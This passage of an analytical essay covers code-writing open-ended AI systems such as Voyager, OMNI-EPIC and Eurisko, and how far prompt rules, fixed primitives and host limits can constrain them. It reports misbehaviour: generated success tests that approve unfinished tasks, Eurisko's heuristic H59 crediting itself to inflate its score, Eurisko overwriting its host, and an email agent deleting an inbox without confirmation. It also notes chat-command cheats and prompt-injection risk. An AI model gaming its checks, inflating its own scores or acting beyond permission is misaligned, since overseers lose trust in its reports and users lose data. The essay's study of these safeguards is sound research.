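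The game server enforces the same limits on every program, old or new, until the game itself changes. MineDojo, which publishes Voyager's code, tested it on Minecraft 1.19. The game's developer added copper swords in 2025, so the previously impossible task of making one became possible in later versions without any change to Voyager's vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues banned building tasks because the version of GPT-4 they used could not process images, and the player's status does not show whether a house has a roof. They banned planting for the same reason, although the checker's prompt contains an example in which it confirms planting from a list of nearby blocks. These bans applied to the purpose of a task, which makes them content rules. The operation `placeItem` remained available because a player has to place a crafting table or a furnace before using it.

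Voyager could therefore already build without anyone adding a building operation. In a separate demonstration, people took over checking the results or broke a large project into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, an obsidian frame that leads to another world.

### Where the game's rules stop

The server settings determine how strict the game's rules are. In Voyager's installation instructions, MineDojo tells users to open the game world with cheats allowed, which lets players create items from nothing by typing commands in the chat window. The code prompt tells GPT-4 to use `bot.chat` to report progress.

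A program could therefore get a diamond without mining one by sending a command as a chat message. The checker would probably mark the task complete, since it judges mining tasks by the inventory. This server setting expands what Voyager can do more than any number of saved skills could, although none of the five skills printed in the paper sends such a command.

The game server also cannot limit what a program does outside the game. Voyager requires Node.js, which runs JavaScript directly on a computer instead of inside a web browser. Unless someone restricts it, code in Node.js can read and delete files and connect to the network. MineDojo's installation steps do not include setting up a sandbox, which would isolate the program from the rest of the machine.

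*Mindcraft*, another framework for Minecraft agents that write code, handles this risk more openly. Code writing is off by default, and users must enable it through a setting called `allow_insecure_coding`. Generated code runs in a sandbox, but the documentation warns that it is still vulnerable to injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions for the model in text that it will read. It therefore advises against connecting an agent to a public server with code writing turned on.

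### A fishing skill that need not end

One of the skills that Wang and colleagues published is `catchFiveFishSafely`. It makes a fishing rod if the player has none, finds water and fishes five times. Simplified, its search for water is:

```
while (!water) {
    water = await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, findWater);
}
```

The function `exploreUntil` walks in one direction for up to 60 seconds and returns nothing if it finds no water. The loop then calls it again in the same direction until it finds some. A player near a lake finds water in seconds, but one stuck in a dry cave could stay in the loop forever. The fishing part also has no retry limit. If something cancels a cast, the program subtracts one from its count and tries again.

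The instruction not to write infinite loops did not prevent this. GPT-4 may not have treated these loops as infinite, since both have a stopping condition, but whether the search stops depends on the landscape. The saving process hides the problem, because a program that never finishes never reaches the checker, and so the library contains programs that happened to finish where Voyager first tried them.

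JavaScript already allowed endless loops, so this skill adds nothing to the reach of the language. What changes is how easily an endless loop gets into a new program. Suppose GPT-4 later writes this one:

```
async function cookFiveFish(bot) {
    await catchFiveFishSafely(bot);
    await smeltItem(bot, "cod", "coal", 5);
}
```

Like the level that called `tidy`, this program would pass a filter that checks only its own text, because both loops are inside the saved skill. GPT-4 could detect them if `catchFiveFishSafely` is among the five skills in its prompt. But if a third program calls `cookFiveFish`, the prompt for that program might show only `cookFiveFish`, and the loops would be two levels down. Voyager encourages this kind of nesting by instructing GPT-4 to reuse the programs it is shown and to write functions that others can build on. `catchFiveFishSafely` itself calls `craftFishingRod`,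 which is also outside the supplied base.

A limit inside each skill would still let the total time multiply when skills call one another, as in the doubling example. If `catchFiveFishSafely` gave up after ten searches, it would spend at most ten minutes looking for water. A skill that retried it ten times could spend 100 minutes, and a skill that retried that one ten times could spend 1,000. One time limit on the whole run covers all the nested calls.

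Voyager's software can set such a limit. The code YuShu published for ADAM, a later Minecraft agent that uses Voyager's game environment, sets a timeout of 180, presumably in seconds, on requests to that environment. A generated program can't get around this timeout through its wording, as it might with an instruction in English. However, the timeout only limits how long the caller waits, and the program keeps running unless something also stops it.

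Some of Voyager's primitives have built-in limits. According to *Project structure of: MineDojo/Voyager*, a machine-written index of the code, `craftItem` reports an error after ten tries. Every skill that crafts through `craftItem` inherits this limit. The fishing skill catches fish by calling `bot.fish()` directly, so the limit in `craftItem` doesn't apply to its retries.

### Approval in one situation, reuse in another

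Another published skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, works only if the player already has a log, so a single successful run can fail to reveal its bug. The skill first checks the player's inventory for a log and records the type of wood. If there is no log, it calls `mineWoodLog` to get one but doesn't check the inventory again. The wood type is still missing when the skill tries to craft planks, so it passes an invalid item name to the game.

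The checker must have approved `craftWoodenPlanks` after a run in which the bug did not matter. The library stores it as a success, but a later skill that calls it with an empty inventory will fail. In the game, the player loses some time. Differences between the tested situation and later ones matter more when agents save skills on ordinary computers, where a mistake can affect real files.

In a third example, Voyager may have overwritten a skill. Wang and colleagues list the skill as `smeltFiveRawIronV2`, but the function inside is still called `smeltFiveRawIron`. The "V2" suggests that Voyager wrote a second version under the old name. If so, any skill that called the first version changed too, as `gate` did when the system replaced `post`.

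### What the library changed in 2023

The original experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their absolute scores are out of date. Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting GPT-4 for code, 3.3 times as many items as the other agents tested.

Without the skill library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages. The table shows the average number of iterations Voyager needed, in successful runs, to make its first tool of each material.

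| First tool | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 (3 of 3 runs) | 7 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Stone | 11 (3 of 3 runs) | 9 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Iron | 21 (3 of 3 runs) | 29 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | none (0 of 3 runs) |

The library made little difference to the early tools. For diamonds, one of three runs succeeded with the library and none without it, which is weak evidence that it helped. The plateau fits DreamCoder's results on search, since saved skills shortened the long programs and so made them more likely to be correct within four attempts.

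The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues emptied the player's inventory and moved Voyager to a new world. They gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, and three tries at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 tries with its library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library mainly saved time, since tasks took 18 to 21 iterations on average with it and 26 to 36 without it.

The parts of Voyager that choose tasks and check results had large effects on its performance, though neither writes code. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with random items, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many of the tasks came up before it had the means to do them. Removing the checker cut the number by 73%. Both jobs depend on a model's judgement, as do Voyager's content rules.

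Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, an agent that splits a goal into smaller ones. AutoGPT had failed in all 12 tries on the unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded in four. AutoGPT chooses its subgoals differently and has no checker like Voyager's, so it used the skills without the safeguards that were in place when Voyager saved them. Copying the code does not copy the rules in Voyager's task prompt, but the game server applies the same rules to both agents.

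### Designers who widen the base

In Voyager, GPT-4 extends the library while the designers leave the base of primitive skills fixed. In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) expanded the base themselves, supplying 40 primitive skills to Voyager's 18, and built another 183 "compositional" skills from them. They argued that earlier Minecraft agents spent their effort on gathering materials and making tools because their set of actions was too narrow.

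Eight of the 40 primitives are spatial skills, which let the agent act at particular coordinates. Whether they are added primitives in the sense used here depends on the starting language. Liu and colleagues built them on Mineflayer, which a Voyager program can also call directly if GPT-4 ignores the instruction to avoid raw calls. If the starting language includes everything Mineflayer offers, they are defined functions. If Voyager's designers had enforced an allowlist of its 18 primitives, some of the new ones could have had effects that no combination of those 18 would produce.

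The compositional skills check their own requirements. If a player without an iron pickaxe runs `mineDiamond`, the skill first runs `craftIronPickaxe`, which can call other skills to get the materials. Liu and colleagues ran the diamond task 120 times. The player got a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of runs, within ten minutes in 92.5%, and within 15 minutes in every run.

At run time, Odyssey's language model does not write new skills. It breaks a goal into steps, retrieves five candidate skills for each step and picks one to run. A person could read all 223 skills beforehand, which is impossible when a model is still writing the library. However, the agent can't use a skill until someone supplies it. The library includes skills for planting crops and breeding animals, so Odyssey deliberately allows planting, which Voyager had banned.

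ADAM's designers also fixed the actions in advance, but the agent gains access to them gradually. YuShu's code comes with more than 40 ready-made programs for moving, gathering and crafting. The agent starts with one unlocked action, and learning how to obtain a new item can unlock others from a table the designers wrote. Its usable vocabulary grows as it plays, but only in ways the designers specified.

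### Lifting a ban by editing a prompt

In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) modified Voyager to encourage building. They deleted the lines that discouraged construction, changed the overall goal to building as many diverse things as possible, and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can interpret images. A virtual camera at the player's head position took screenshots, which the model used to choose tasks, write code and check results.

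The screenshots added information but no new actions. The player could already place blocks, so the ban on building had never limited the actions available to Voyager. Smyth and Suglia describe the original as incapable of building tasks. This is true of its unassisted play, but the earlier house and portal show that it could build with help from someone who could see the result.

Over 12 runs of 50 iterations each, the new system completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run. In a separate test, Smyth and Suglia assigned five structures and gave the system ten tries at each. It completed the pole seven times, the staircase six times, the wall and the pyramid twice each, and the Nether portal once.

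They also compared the checker's verdicts with their own. The checker approved 20 of the 50 attempts, and 18 of those approvals were correct. The two mistakes were among the four pyramids it approved. In normal operation, the system saves whatever the checker approves, so a program that builds a faulty pyramid could enter the library as a pyramid skill and be reused in larger buildings.

The experiment also provides direct evidence of how well instructions work as limits. Smyth and Suglia told GPT-4o to move the player if something blocked the view in a screenshot, and they report that it often didn't. Later models may follow such instructions more reliably, but a model still has to follow them every time it writes a program. If it fails once and the checker approves the result, the faulty program stays in the library, where later programs can use it.

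### Robots that write their own skills

Wang and colleagues wrote that using Voyager on physical robots would require people to add safety constraints. Robot programming has since adopted the same method of saving code. In the SEAR experiments, some saved skills came from another model or a different simulator.

Reusing a skill in a different simulator adds a risk, because the same code can behave differently there. This risk is smaller within one version of Minecraft. For example, a saved gripping routine may close the fingers until a sensor detects contact. If the sensor detects contact later in the second simulator than in the first, the same code squeezes harder.

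The difference between requesting a limit and enforcing it matters more for a robot. Suppose its designers want the arm to move slowly near people. An instruction in the prompt can influence the programs a model writes later, but it does not slow down skills already in the library. A limit set in the motor controller applies to every program, including skills borrowed from another model. But the controller cannot distinguish handing someone a cup from handing them a knife, so a rule about what the robot may hand over still needs something that can evaluate the task.

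## OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as Python code for one simulator

Voyager's designers fixed the game and let GPT-4 choose goals inside it. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models also write the world, its rules, the rewards and the test of success. The system trains simulated robots on tasks that get harder as the robots improve. OMNI stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", and EPIC for "environments programmed in code".

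### From description to archive

The archive contains an English description and Python code for every task that the system has tried to teach a robot. People wrote the first three descriptions, which were to cross a bridge with gaps, climb a flight of stairs and kick a ball into a goal. Each new task goes through six steps:

1. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves similar ones, five that a robot learned and five that a robot failed to learn. The language model Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and suitably difficult.
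2. Claude 3 Opus writes a Python environment for the description, following five example environments. If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. Another model, GPT-4o, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. The system discards the task if GPT-4o finds it uninteresting.
4. A learning program controls the robot and practises the task for two million steps, adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. It starts from what it learned on the most similar task it has mastered.
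5. A function in the generated code, `get_success`, decides whether the robot completed the task.
6. If the robot succeeded, the task joins the archive as learned. If not, a model revises the environment once and training starts again. A task that the robot still can't do joins the archive as a failure.

The archive grows without limit, but new environments do not call old ones, as they would in a skill library. Each environment is a separate file that defines its own helper functions, such as `create_box`, so a reader can find nearly all of a task's calls to the simulator in one place. No loop is buried two levels of function calls down, as one could be in Voyager's fishing skill. The archive gives the language model examples to imitate, which makes it more likely to write some tasks without changing which tasks it can write.

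### What the designers fixed

Faldor and colleagues limited this version to one simulator, PyBullet, which calculates how objects move and collide. The robot in their main experiments, R2D2, has six actions: go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, jump and do nothing. The training program calls the same few functions in every environment. `reset` prepares a new attempt, `step` advances the world by a moment, and others return the reward and whether the attempt is over.

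| Part of a task | Who chooses it | What generated code can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Faldor and colleagues | Move any object directly, whatever the physics would have done |
| Robot and its six actions | Faldor and colleagues | Change an action before the robot receives it, or move the robot directly |
| Functions that the training program calls | Faldor and colleagues | Fill them in, but not do without them |
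| Imported Python modules | Faldor and colleagues, by an instruction in the prompt | Import others, if the model ignores the instruction |
| Objects, layout and moving parts | Claude 3 Opus | Create anything PyBullet can represent |
| Rewards, endings and test of success | Claude 3 Opus | Use any rule Python can calculate |

This base is much larger than Voyager's list of 18 primitives, because each environment has access to PyBullet's whole interface and to Python itself. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the import statements, which load only the numerical library NumPy and the robot's code. Python would still run an extra import unless something outside the program prevented it, and even without one, the program could use NumPy to write files to disk.

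### Moving objects from an unchanged base

Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations to see how varied the tasks could become. They trained no robots and assumed that a robot could learn every task. Nothing in the three starting tasks moved by itself, but the run produced many tasks with moving platforms and obstacles, and with buttons and levers for the robot to activate. Other tasks involved fetching objects from connected rooms or delivering them to containers.

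These tasks were new compared with the starting descriptions, but the system already had what it needed to create moving platforms before the first iteration. The example environments include a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button, and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever. PyBullet also has a function that puts an object at any chosen position, so code that calls it at every step can make any object move.

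The lava is only a bumpy orange surface and a rule that the attempt ends if the robot touches it. A model could make "fire" the same way in a simulator that has no operation for burning. In the small grid language, leaving out `ignite` kept fire out of every level because blocks and walls could not stand in for it. In a general programming language, leaving out an operation rules out its physical effect, but a model can still write an imitation, which may be all that a training task needs.

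### A construction site in Python

Faldor and colleagues published the full code for one task from this run, "Construction Site Cleanup". According to its description, a robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris, one at a time, and put each in the right bin. It must avoid a bulldozer that drives around a rectangle and an excavator that swings its arm through a half-circle. The robot has ten minutes to finish the cleanup and return to its starting point.

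The code calls PyBullet directly to create these objects. The bulldozer is a yellow box, and this simplified code moves it:

```
at every step:
    x = start_x + 2.0 * sin(2π * time / 20)
    y = start_y + 1.5 * sin(2π * time / 30)
    put the bulldozer at (x, y)
```

The bulldozer stays inside a 4-by-3-meter area, as described, but follows a looping curve instead of the edges of a rectangle. The excavator is a sphere that moves in a full circle and has no arm. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them.

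R2D2 has no way of picking anything up. The code deals with this by changing what counts:

```
if the robot touches a piece:
    picked[piece] = True
if picked[piece] and the piece touches its bin:
    placed[piece] = True

success = every piece is placed and the robot is near its start
```

A robot can therefore pass by pushing each piece against the correct block. The success test also does not check for collisions, which only reduce the robot's reward by one point at each step in which they occur. A robot that repeatedly drove into the bulldozer could still pass, although the task description includes avoiding the vehicles.

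The published prompts instruct the model not to suggest tasks that involve picking up or carrying, and to keep each reward between −10 and 10. This task requires the robot to carry debris and gives a reward of 100 for finishing. Faldor and colleagues may have used different prompts to generate this task. If they used the published ones, the task violates both instructions, and nothing in the system blocked it.

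### When the generator writes the test

Faldor and colleagues expected `get_success` to be harder to exploit than the reward, because the robot does not learn from it directly. In a task about running forward, for example, the reward might encourage speed and a smooth gait, while the success test only checks how far the robot got. In the construction site task, however, the success test reads the `placed` values, which the reward function sets, so the same loose definition of picking something up affects both.

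Other published tasks have simpler errors. In one, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, but `get_success` measures the distance from the robot to the zone, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone without the cube. In another, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. The test only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, so it can pass by driving into the wall's side.

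Faldor and colleagues report that in one run with real training, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, while GPT-4o rejected one more as uninteresting. They also had 50 people judge from videos whether robots had succeeded at tasks, and these judgments matched the generated tests 72.7% of the time. This figure combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so it's hard to tell from it how many of the learned tasks were really learned. If people had judged 72.7% of the attempts successful, a test that approved every attempt would have had the same agreement rate.

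A wrong approval affects later tasks as well. The learning program may start its next task from behavior that never worked, and the faulty code may enter Claude 3 Opus's prompt as an example of success. Removing parts of this feedback greatly reduced the number of tasks robots learned. They learned only seven when Faldor and colleagues hid the failed tasks from the model, and none when the team removed the instruction to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. However, these counts also come from the generated tests, which can approve tasks that failed.

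A model that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding, which a separate judge would avoid. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues tried using models that can interpret images as judges, showing them one snapshot per second of the attempt, but found them too inaccurate. Smyth and Suglia had more success a year later with GPT-4o judging Minecraft buildings. Even a perfect judge of success would not enforce a content rule, because a robot can succeed at a task the designers never wanted.

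### Letting the system replace its simulator

Faldor and colleagues call the ability to generate any possible learning environment "Darwin Completeness", following earlier work by Clune, who also helped develop OMNI-EPIC. They say OMNI-EPIC does not have this ability yet, mainly because of PyBullet's limits. They propose letting the system download, install and modify simulators, or write new ones. Python can express any computable function, so in principle such a system could create any computable environment.

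Editing PyBullet would change the host, whereas saving a defined function would not. Unfolding the construction-site task leaves ordinary Python and calls such as `createMultiBody`, and PyBullet determines what those calls do. If the system edited PyBullet so that objects pass through each other, every archived task with a wall would change, and earlier approvals of those tasks would no longer apply.

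Writing a new simulator is a less clear case. A generated `step` function can already calculate how water flows and move thousands of small spheres to match, just as it moves the bulldozer, so a simulator written in plain Python adds nothing to what Python can compute. It may make some environments far easier to write. But it also removes any protection that depended on the old simulator. If a designer had built a speed limit for robot arms into PyBullet, the limit would not apply in a simulator written by the system.

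Installing software requires network access and runs code that the designers may never have read. Darwin Completeness does not require it, because a system on an isolated computer could still write its own simulators and generate any computable environment that fits in memory. Designers can therefore decide what a system may simulate separately from what it may do in the real world.

A Darwin Complete generator by definition has no limits on reach within simulation. Its possible tasks include some that train a robot to injure people, and designers can exclude these only with a content rule. OMNI-EPIC's prompt contains one, which requires the model's designs to do no harm to humans and to fit human values. Like Voyager's ban on building, this rule works only if the model follows it.

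### Dreaming in Code: free rules, fixed achievements

Two of OMNI-EPIC's developers later worked on a system that gives the generator less control over what counts as success. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write practice levels for Craftax, a game of survival, exploration and combat. The levels are meant to make an agent better at the ordinary game.

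The model writes each level in Python, and the game's engine runs it. The code can arrange the terrain, place creatures, give the player equipment and change rules such as how much damage an attack does. However, the goal of a level must be a combination of achievements that the game already recognises, so the model cannot invent a new achievement or write its own test for one.

The reward is also mostly fixed:

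```
reward = (normal game reward, except for achievements
          already satisfied at the start)
         + (bonus, if the agent reaches the level's goal)
```

The exception prevents a level from giving the agent an item and then rewarding it for having that item. The bonus is at least twice the agent's average total reward in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, agents collected easy rewards and ignored the level's goal. The language model then had no way to distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent had not attempted.

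The model can still make an achievement easy, for example by weakening the creature the agent has to defeat. To keep training tied to the real game, Mitsides and colleagues ran 20% of it in the unmodified version. They also measured final performance there, and the agent's average total reward was 17% higher than with the best competing method. It also won some late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. OMNI-EPIC has no comparable outside measure, because each of its tasks comes with its own test. Dreaming in Code has one because it limits its goals to the game's list of achievements.

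Both systems generate new rules as well as new goals. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) treat these as different kinds of growth. They define a task as a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test of success. They define an environment as the rules that determine what an agent can do, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Changing the damage formula in Craftax creates a new environment by this definition. But the engine's interface allowed that change from the beginning, so a steady supply of new environments doesn't mean that the range of environments the generator can produce is growing.

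Zhang and colleagues also compare environments written in code with learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what an agent will see next. They consider code easier to control and verify, but think world models can cover a wider range. A world model has no list of operations to check and no functions to unfold, so a designer who wants to keep fire out of one has to examine what it produces.

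### Whether open-endedness needs new primitives

If a system needs new primitives to keep producing new things, a fixed base will eventually stop its progress, and designers will feel pressure to remove that base. Researchers disagree about whether new primitives are necessary, partly because they use the word "primitive" differently.

Momennejad and Raileanu argue that a finite set of primitives is enough if the system also learns a grammar for combining them. Their examples from nature include the immune system, which assembles a practically unlimited variety of antibodies from a limited set of gene segments, including antibodies against microbes the body has never encountered, and electromagnetism, where a few equations describe an endless range of effects. They add that a badly chosen set of primitives can produce infinitely many combinations just as easily, so they see the hard part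 as finding the smallest set that covers the tasks of interest.

They also write about discovering primitives that expand what a system can produce. But their "higher-order primitives" cannot expand the closure, because they are defined functions. Such functions can only make some results easier to find.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that real innovation requires new "representational primitives", such as the concepts of number, entropy and gene. Current AI systems, they say, mostly recombine concepts that people supplied. They offer a formal test of whether a new primitive, π, is a real advance for a family of tasks, F. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it finds none. L′(f) is the same quantity after adding π, and L(π) is the length of π itself. The test has two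 conditions:

```
(i)   L(π) + Σ L′(f)  <  Σ L(f),  adding over all tasks f in F
(ii)  for some tasks in F,  L(f) = ∞  but  L′(f) < ∞
```

Condition (i) requires π to shorten the solutions by more than its own length, as DreamCoder's rule for new functions does. Condition (ii) requires it to bring some tasks within the budget for the first time. The conditions combine oddly, because if (ii) holds, the right-hand side of (i) is infinite. Condition (i) then holds whenever every task in F has a solution afterwards, however little π shortens the solutions. A primitive that solved 99 of 100 previously impossible tasks would fail (i), because the remaining task would make the left-hand side infinite too.

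The test also depends on the budget, so a defined function can pass it. DreamCoder's function for finding the nth largest number is an example. The starting language could already express sorting, but the program was far too long for brute-force search to find. With the new function, DreamCoder found a short version within a ten-minute budget for a family of sorting problems. Cao and Yang describe DreamCoder as doing a limited version of what they want. Their test therefore measures what a system can find in practice, whereas closure in Momennejad and Raileanu's sense concerns what it can express at all. A system with a fixed base and a growing library could meet both demands.

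Some of Cao and Yang's examples are definitions too. Repeatedly adding 1 to 0 never produces −1, but in a language with pairs of numbers, one can define −1 as the pair (0, 1), meaning 0 minus 1. Their examples also include new measurements, which can provide information that the existing vocabulary could not produce. Galileo needed a telescope to discover that Jupiter has moons, because he could not have learned this from a definition. For an AI system, a new sensor or an internet connection is an added primitive in this stronger sense.

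*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a system with fixed rules and a fixed starting state cannot generate truly new information. But a stream of random numbers supplies new information without adding any operations, so this result does not show that a system needs new primitives either.

A base can be too small, as POET's first encoding was. A general programming language with a physics simulator does not have that problem, and these arguments don't show that novelty would stop if designers kept such a base fixed. Designers would give up only particular effects and information, and they could decide on each one separately.

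Cao and Yang's other concern is harder to reconcile with fixed limits. They point out that a new concept may prove useful only later, on tasks nobody can yet describe, so a fixed test may reject it too early. They want systems to revise their own evaluation standards. In OMNI-EPIC, the prompt given to GPT-4o sets the standard for an interesting task. If the system could rewrite that prompt, it might keep more useful ideas, but it could also remove a content rule without changing the simulator or the task language.

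### Predicting what a generator will produce

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended system chooses its incentives and starting conditions, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy, and influences the results only indirectly. Those results may be so far removed from the starting conditions that nobody can foresee the effect of a small change. Releasing cane toads in Australia, for example, caused great ecological damage without solving the problem the toads were meant to address. But breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer some open-ended processes. Ecoffet and colleagues leave the question open and list the effect of changing the encoding as something to study.

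One suggested test is to run the same system several times from a shared starting point and see how far the runs diverge. Faldor and colleagues did something close to this with OMNI-EPIC. Five training runs began with the same three task descriptions and produced clearly different environments. The system was unpredictable in that respect, but all five runs used the same robot and simulator.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable for an observer. Novelty means that whenever an observer stops learning, some later products will be harder for that observer to predict. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts later products better. Novelty therefore implies that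 anyone judging the system today will find some of its future products less and less predictable. Sheth and colleagues conclude that this limits people's ability to anticipate harm.

The argument is valid for individual products, but it does not extend to every property of them. Consider a generator that makes a row of blocks. Each new level copies the last one and adds one block, and a coin toss decides whether the block is red or blue. An observer who stops watching after level t has to guess n coin tosses to predict level t + n:

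```
chance of a correct prediction = (1/2)ⁿ
```

This chance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the generator is novel. An observer who watches for longer has fewer tosses left to guess, so the generator is also learnable. This simple generator is therefore open-ended by the definition, yet anyone who knows its base can be certain that no level will ever contain fire.

Sheth and colleagues also define risk as the expected harm of a future product, and point out that a system may pass a safety check now and exceed the acceptable risk later. As long as the host also stays the same, a fixed base rules this out for harms that require an operation the system doesn't have, but not for harms that come from how it uses permitted operations. One of their examples is a system that makes scientific discoveries, and it would use the same letters to write harmless discoveries and ones that could help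 people create dangerous biological agents.

They also describe an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software discarded that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. It needed no new operation to do this. A mail server that refused to delete anything without the user's confirmation would have stopped it, because that limit would not depend on the agent's memory.

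Ecoffet and colleagues describe a related problem, selective discovery, in which a system must find good results without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they propose finding as many new robot behaviors as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. Removing an operation can solve this kind of problem only if the catastrophe depends on that operation. A robot that can drive in a world with walls can also crash into them, so the designer needs something that predicts or interrupts the crash.

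A simulator's limits also no longer apply once a robot moves into the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from this transfer, since simulations leave out or misrepresent parts of reality. Keeping fire out of every training task prevents a robot from practising arson, but it also leaves the robot with no training for real fires.

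## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that edit their own code

OMNI-EPIC could write new environments, but it could not rewrite PyBullet or the prompt that defined an interesting task. Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, could edit the rules that ran it and the code that scored them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, rewrites a coding agent but not the loop that tests each new version. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine both raise the question of whether a limit can hold when a system can edit whatever enforces it.

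### Concepts, rules and control in one format

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that searched for new mathematical concepts. AM defined each concept by a short function in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering these functions. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the example of "set of sets", whose function checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

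As AM worked, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, notes that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace the problem to AM's inability to discover new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, for the fields it opened up. Eurisko was an attempt to build a program that could discover its own heuristics.

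Eurisko stores its knowledge in units, each of which is a name with a list of labelled slots. This is part of the unit for a weapon in a space-battle game:

```
Name:       EnergyGun
IsA:        DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysicalGameObject
Worth:      100   (initially 500)
MyWorth:    400   (initially 500)
MyCreator:  DLenat
```

`Worth` rates energy guns as weapons, and `MyWorth` rates how useful the unit has been to the program, both on a scale from 0 to 1,000. After many simulated battles, Eurisko lowered `Worth` because enough armor made ships immune to energy guns. It lowered `MyWorth` after spending time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learning little.

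Each heuristic is a unit too, with slots for its conditions and actions, and so is each kind of slot. The main control loop, which picks a topic and then a task, applies heuristics and reviews the outcome, is also a unit. A heuristic that edits units can therefore edit other heuristics or the loop that runs them. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs.

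### How Eurisko made new rules

Eurisko had more success with heuristics. One heuristic, for generalizing any operation that had often succeeded, led Eurisko to a heuristic called H12. H12's first condition joined several tests with AND, and another heuristic changed the AND to OR. The new version registered as potentially relevant much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it.

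Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, gave each a limited chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One that survived forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. This heuristic limited the rules Eurisko could write in the future, but Eurisko stored it as an ordinary unit that it could edit or delete.

Early heuristics had only two working slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of Lisp. Changing such large blocks of code nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat looked for code that many heuristics shared and gave it its own slot. For example, many heuristics printed something at the end, so he added `ThenFinallyPrint`. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, small edits began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko later learned to add slots itself, about one for every seven new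 heuristics. Like DreamCoder's learned functions, these slots package code that the system could already write, so they change how likely Eurisko is to produce a given heuristic without expanding the set of heuristics it can produce.

Other edits were more dangerous. Lenat gave Eurisko units for about 200 common Lisp functions, including `EQUAL`, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, and `EQ`, which checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko sometimes sped up its own code by replacing `EQUAL` with the faster `EQ`, though most such replacements caused bugs. Studying the difference between the two led it to Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols from which Lisp programs are built. Eurisko could "destroy its environment", in Lenat's words, by overwriting data attached to these atoms, and he found this hard to prevent.

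This case exposes a gap in the unfolding argument, which depends on the host staying the same. Eurisko needed no added primitive to damage its host, because Lisp already included operations that could overwrite it. If a base primitive can change the host, keeping the vocabulary fixed does not guarantee that its effects stay the same.

### The rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first could not see what made it so good. Then he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

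Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have edited any safeguard added to it. Lenat eventually made part of the code unmodifiable. He describes this part as a small "meta-level", but does not say what it contained or whether later heuristics found other ways to raise their scores.

The contents matter, because protecting the scoring formula alone would not have stopped H59. Suppose, as a simplification, that the formula is

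```
score of a rule = total worth of the conjectures
                  that list the rule as a discoverer
```

H59 edits the lists that this formula uses, not the formula itself, so a protected copy of the formula would calculate the same inflated score. To prevent this, the protected code would also have to maintain the lists, for example by recording which rule was running when each conjecture appeared.

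Eurisko also wrote a heuristic to delete all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. In applying it, Eurisko deleted that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem. Lenat calls this lucky. If Eurisko had started with others, it could have deleted many good heuristics first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems, so they test each change on programming problems instead.

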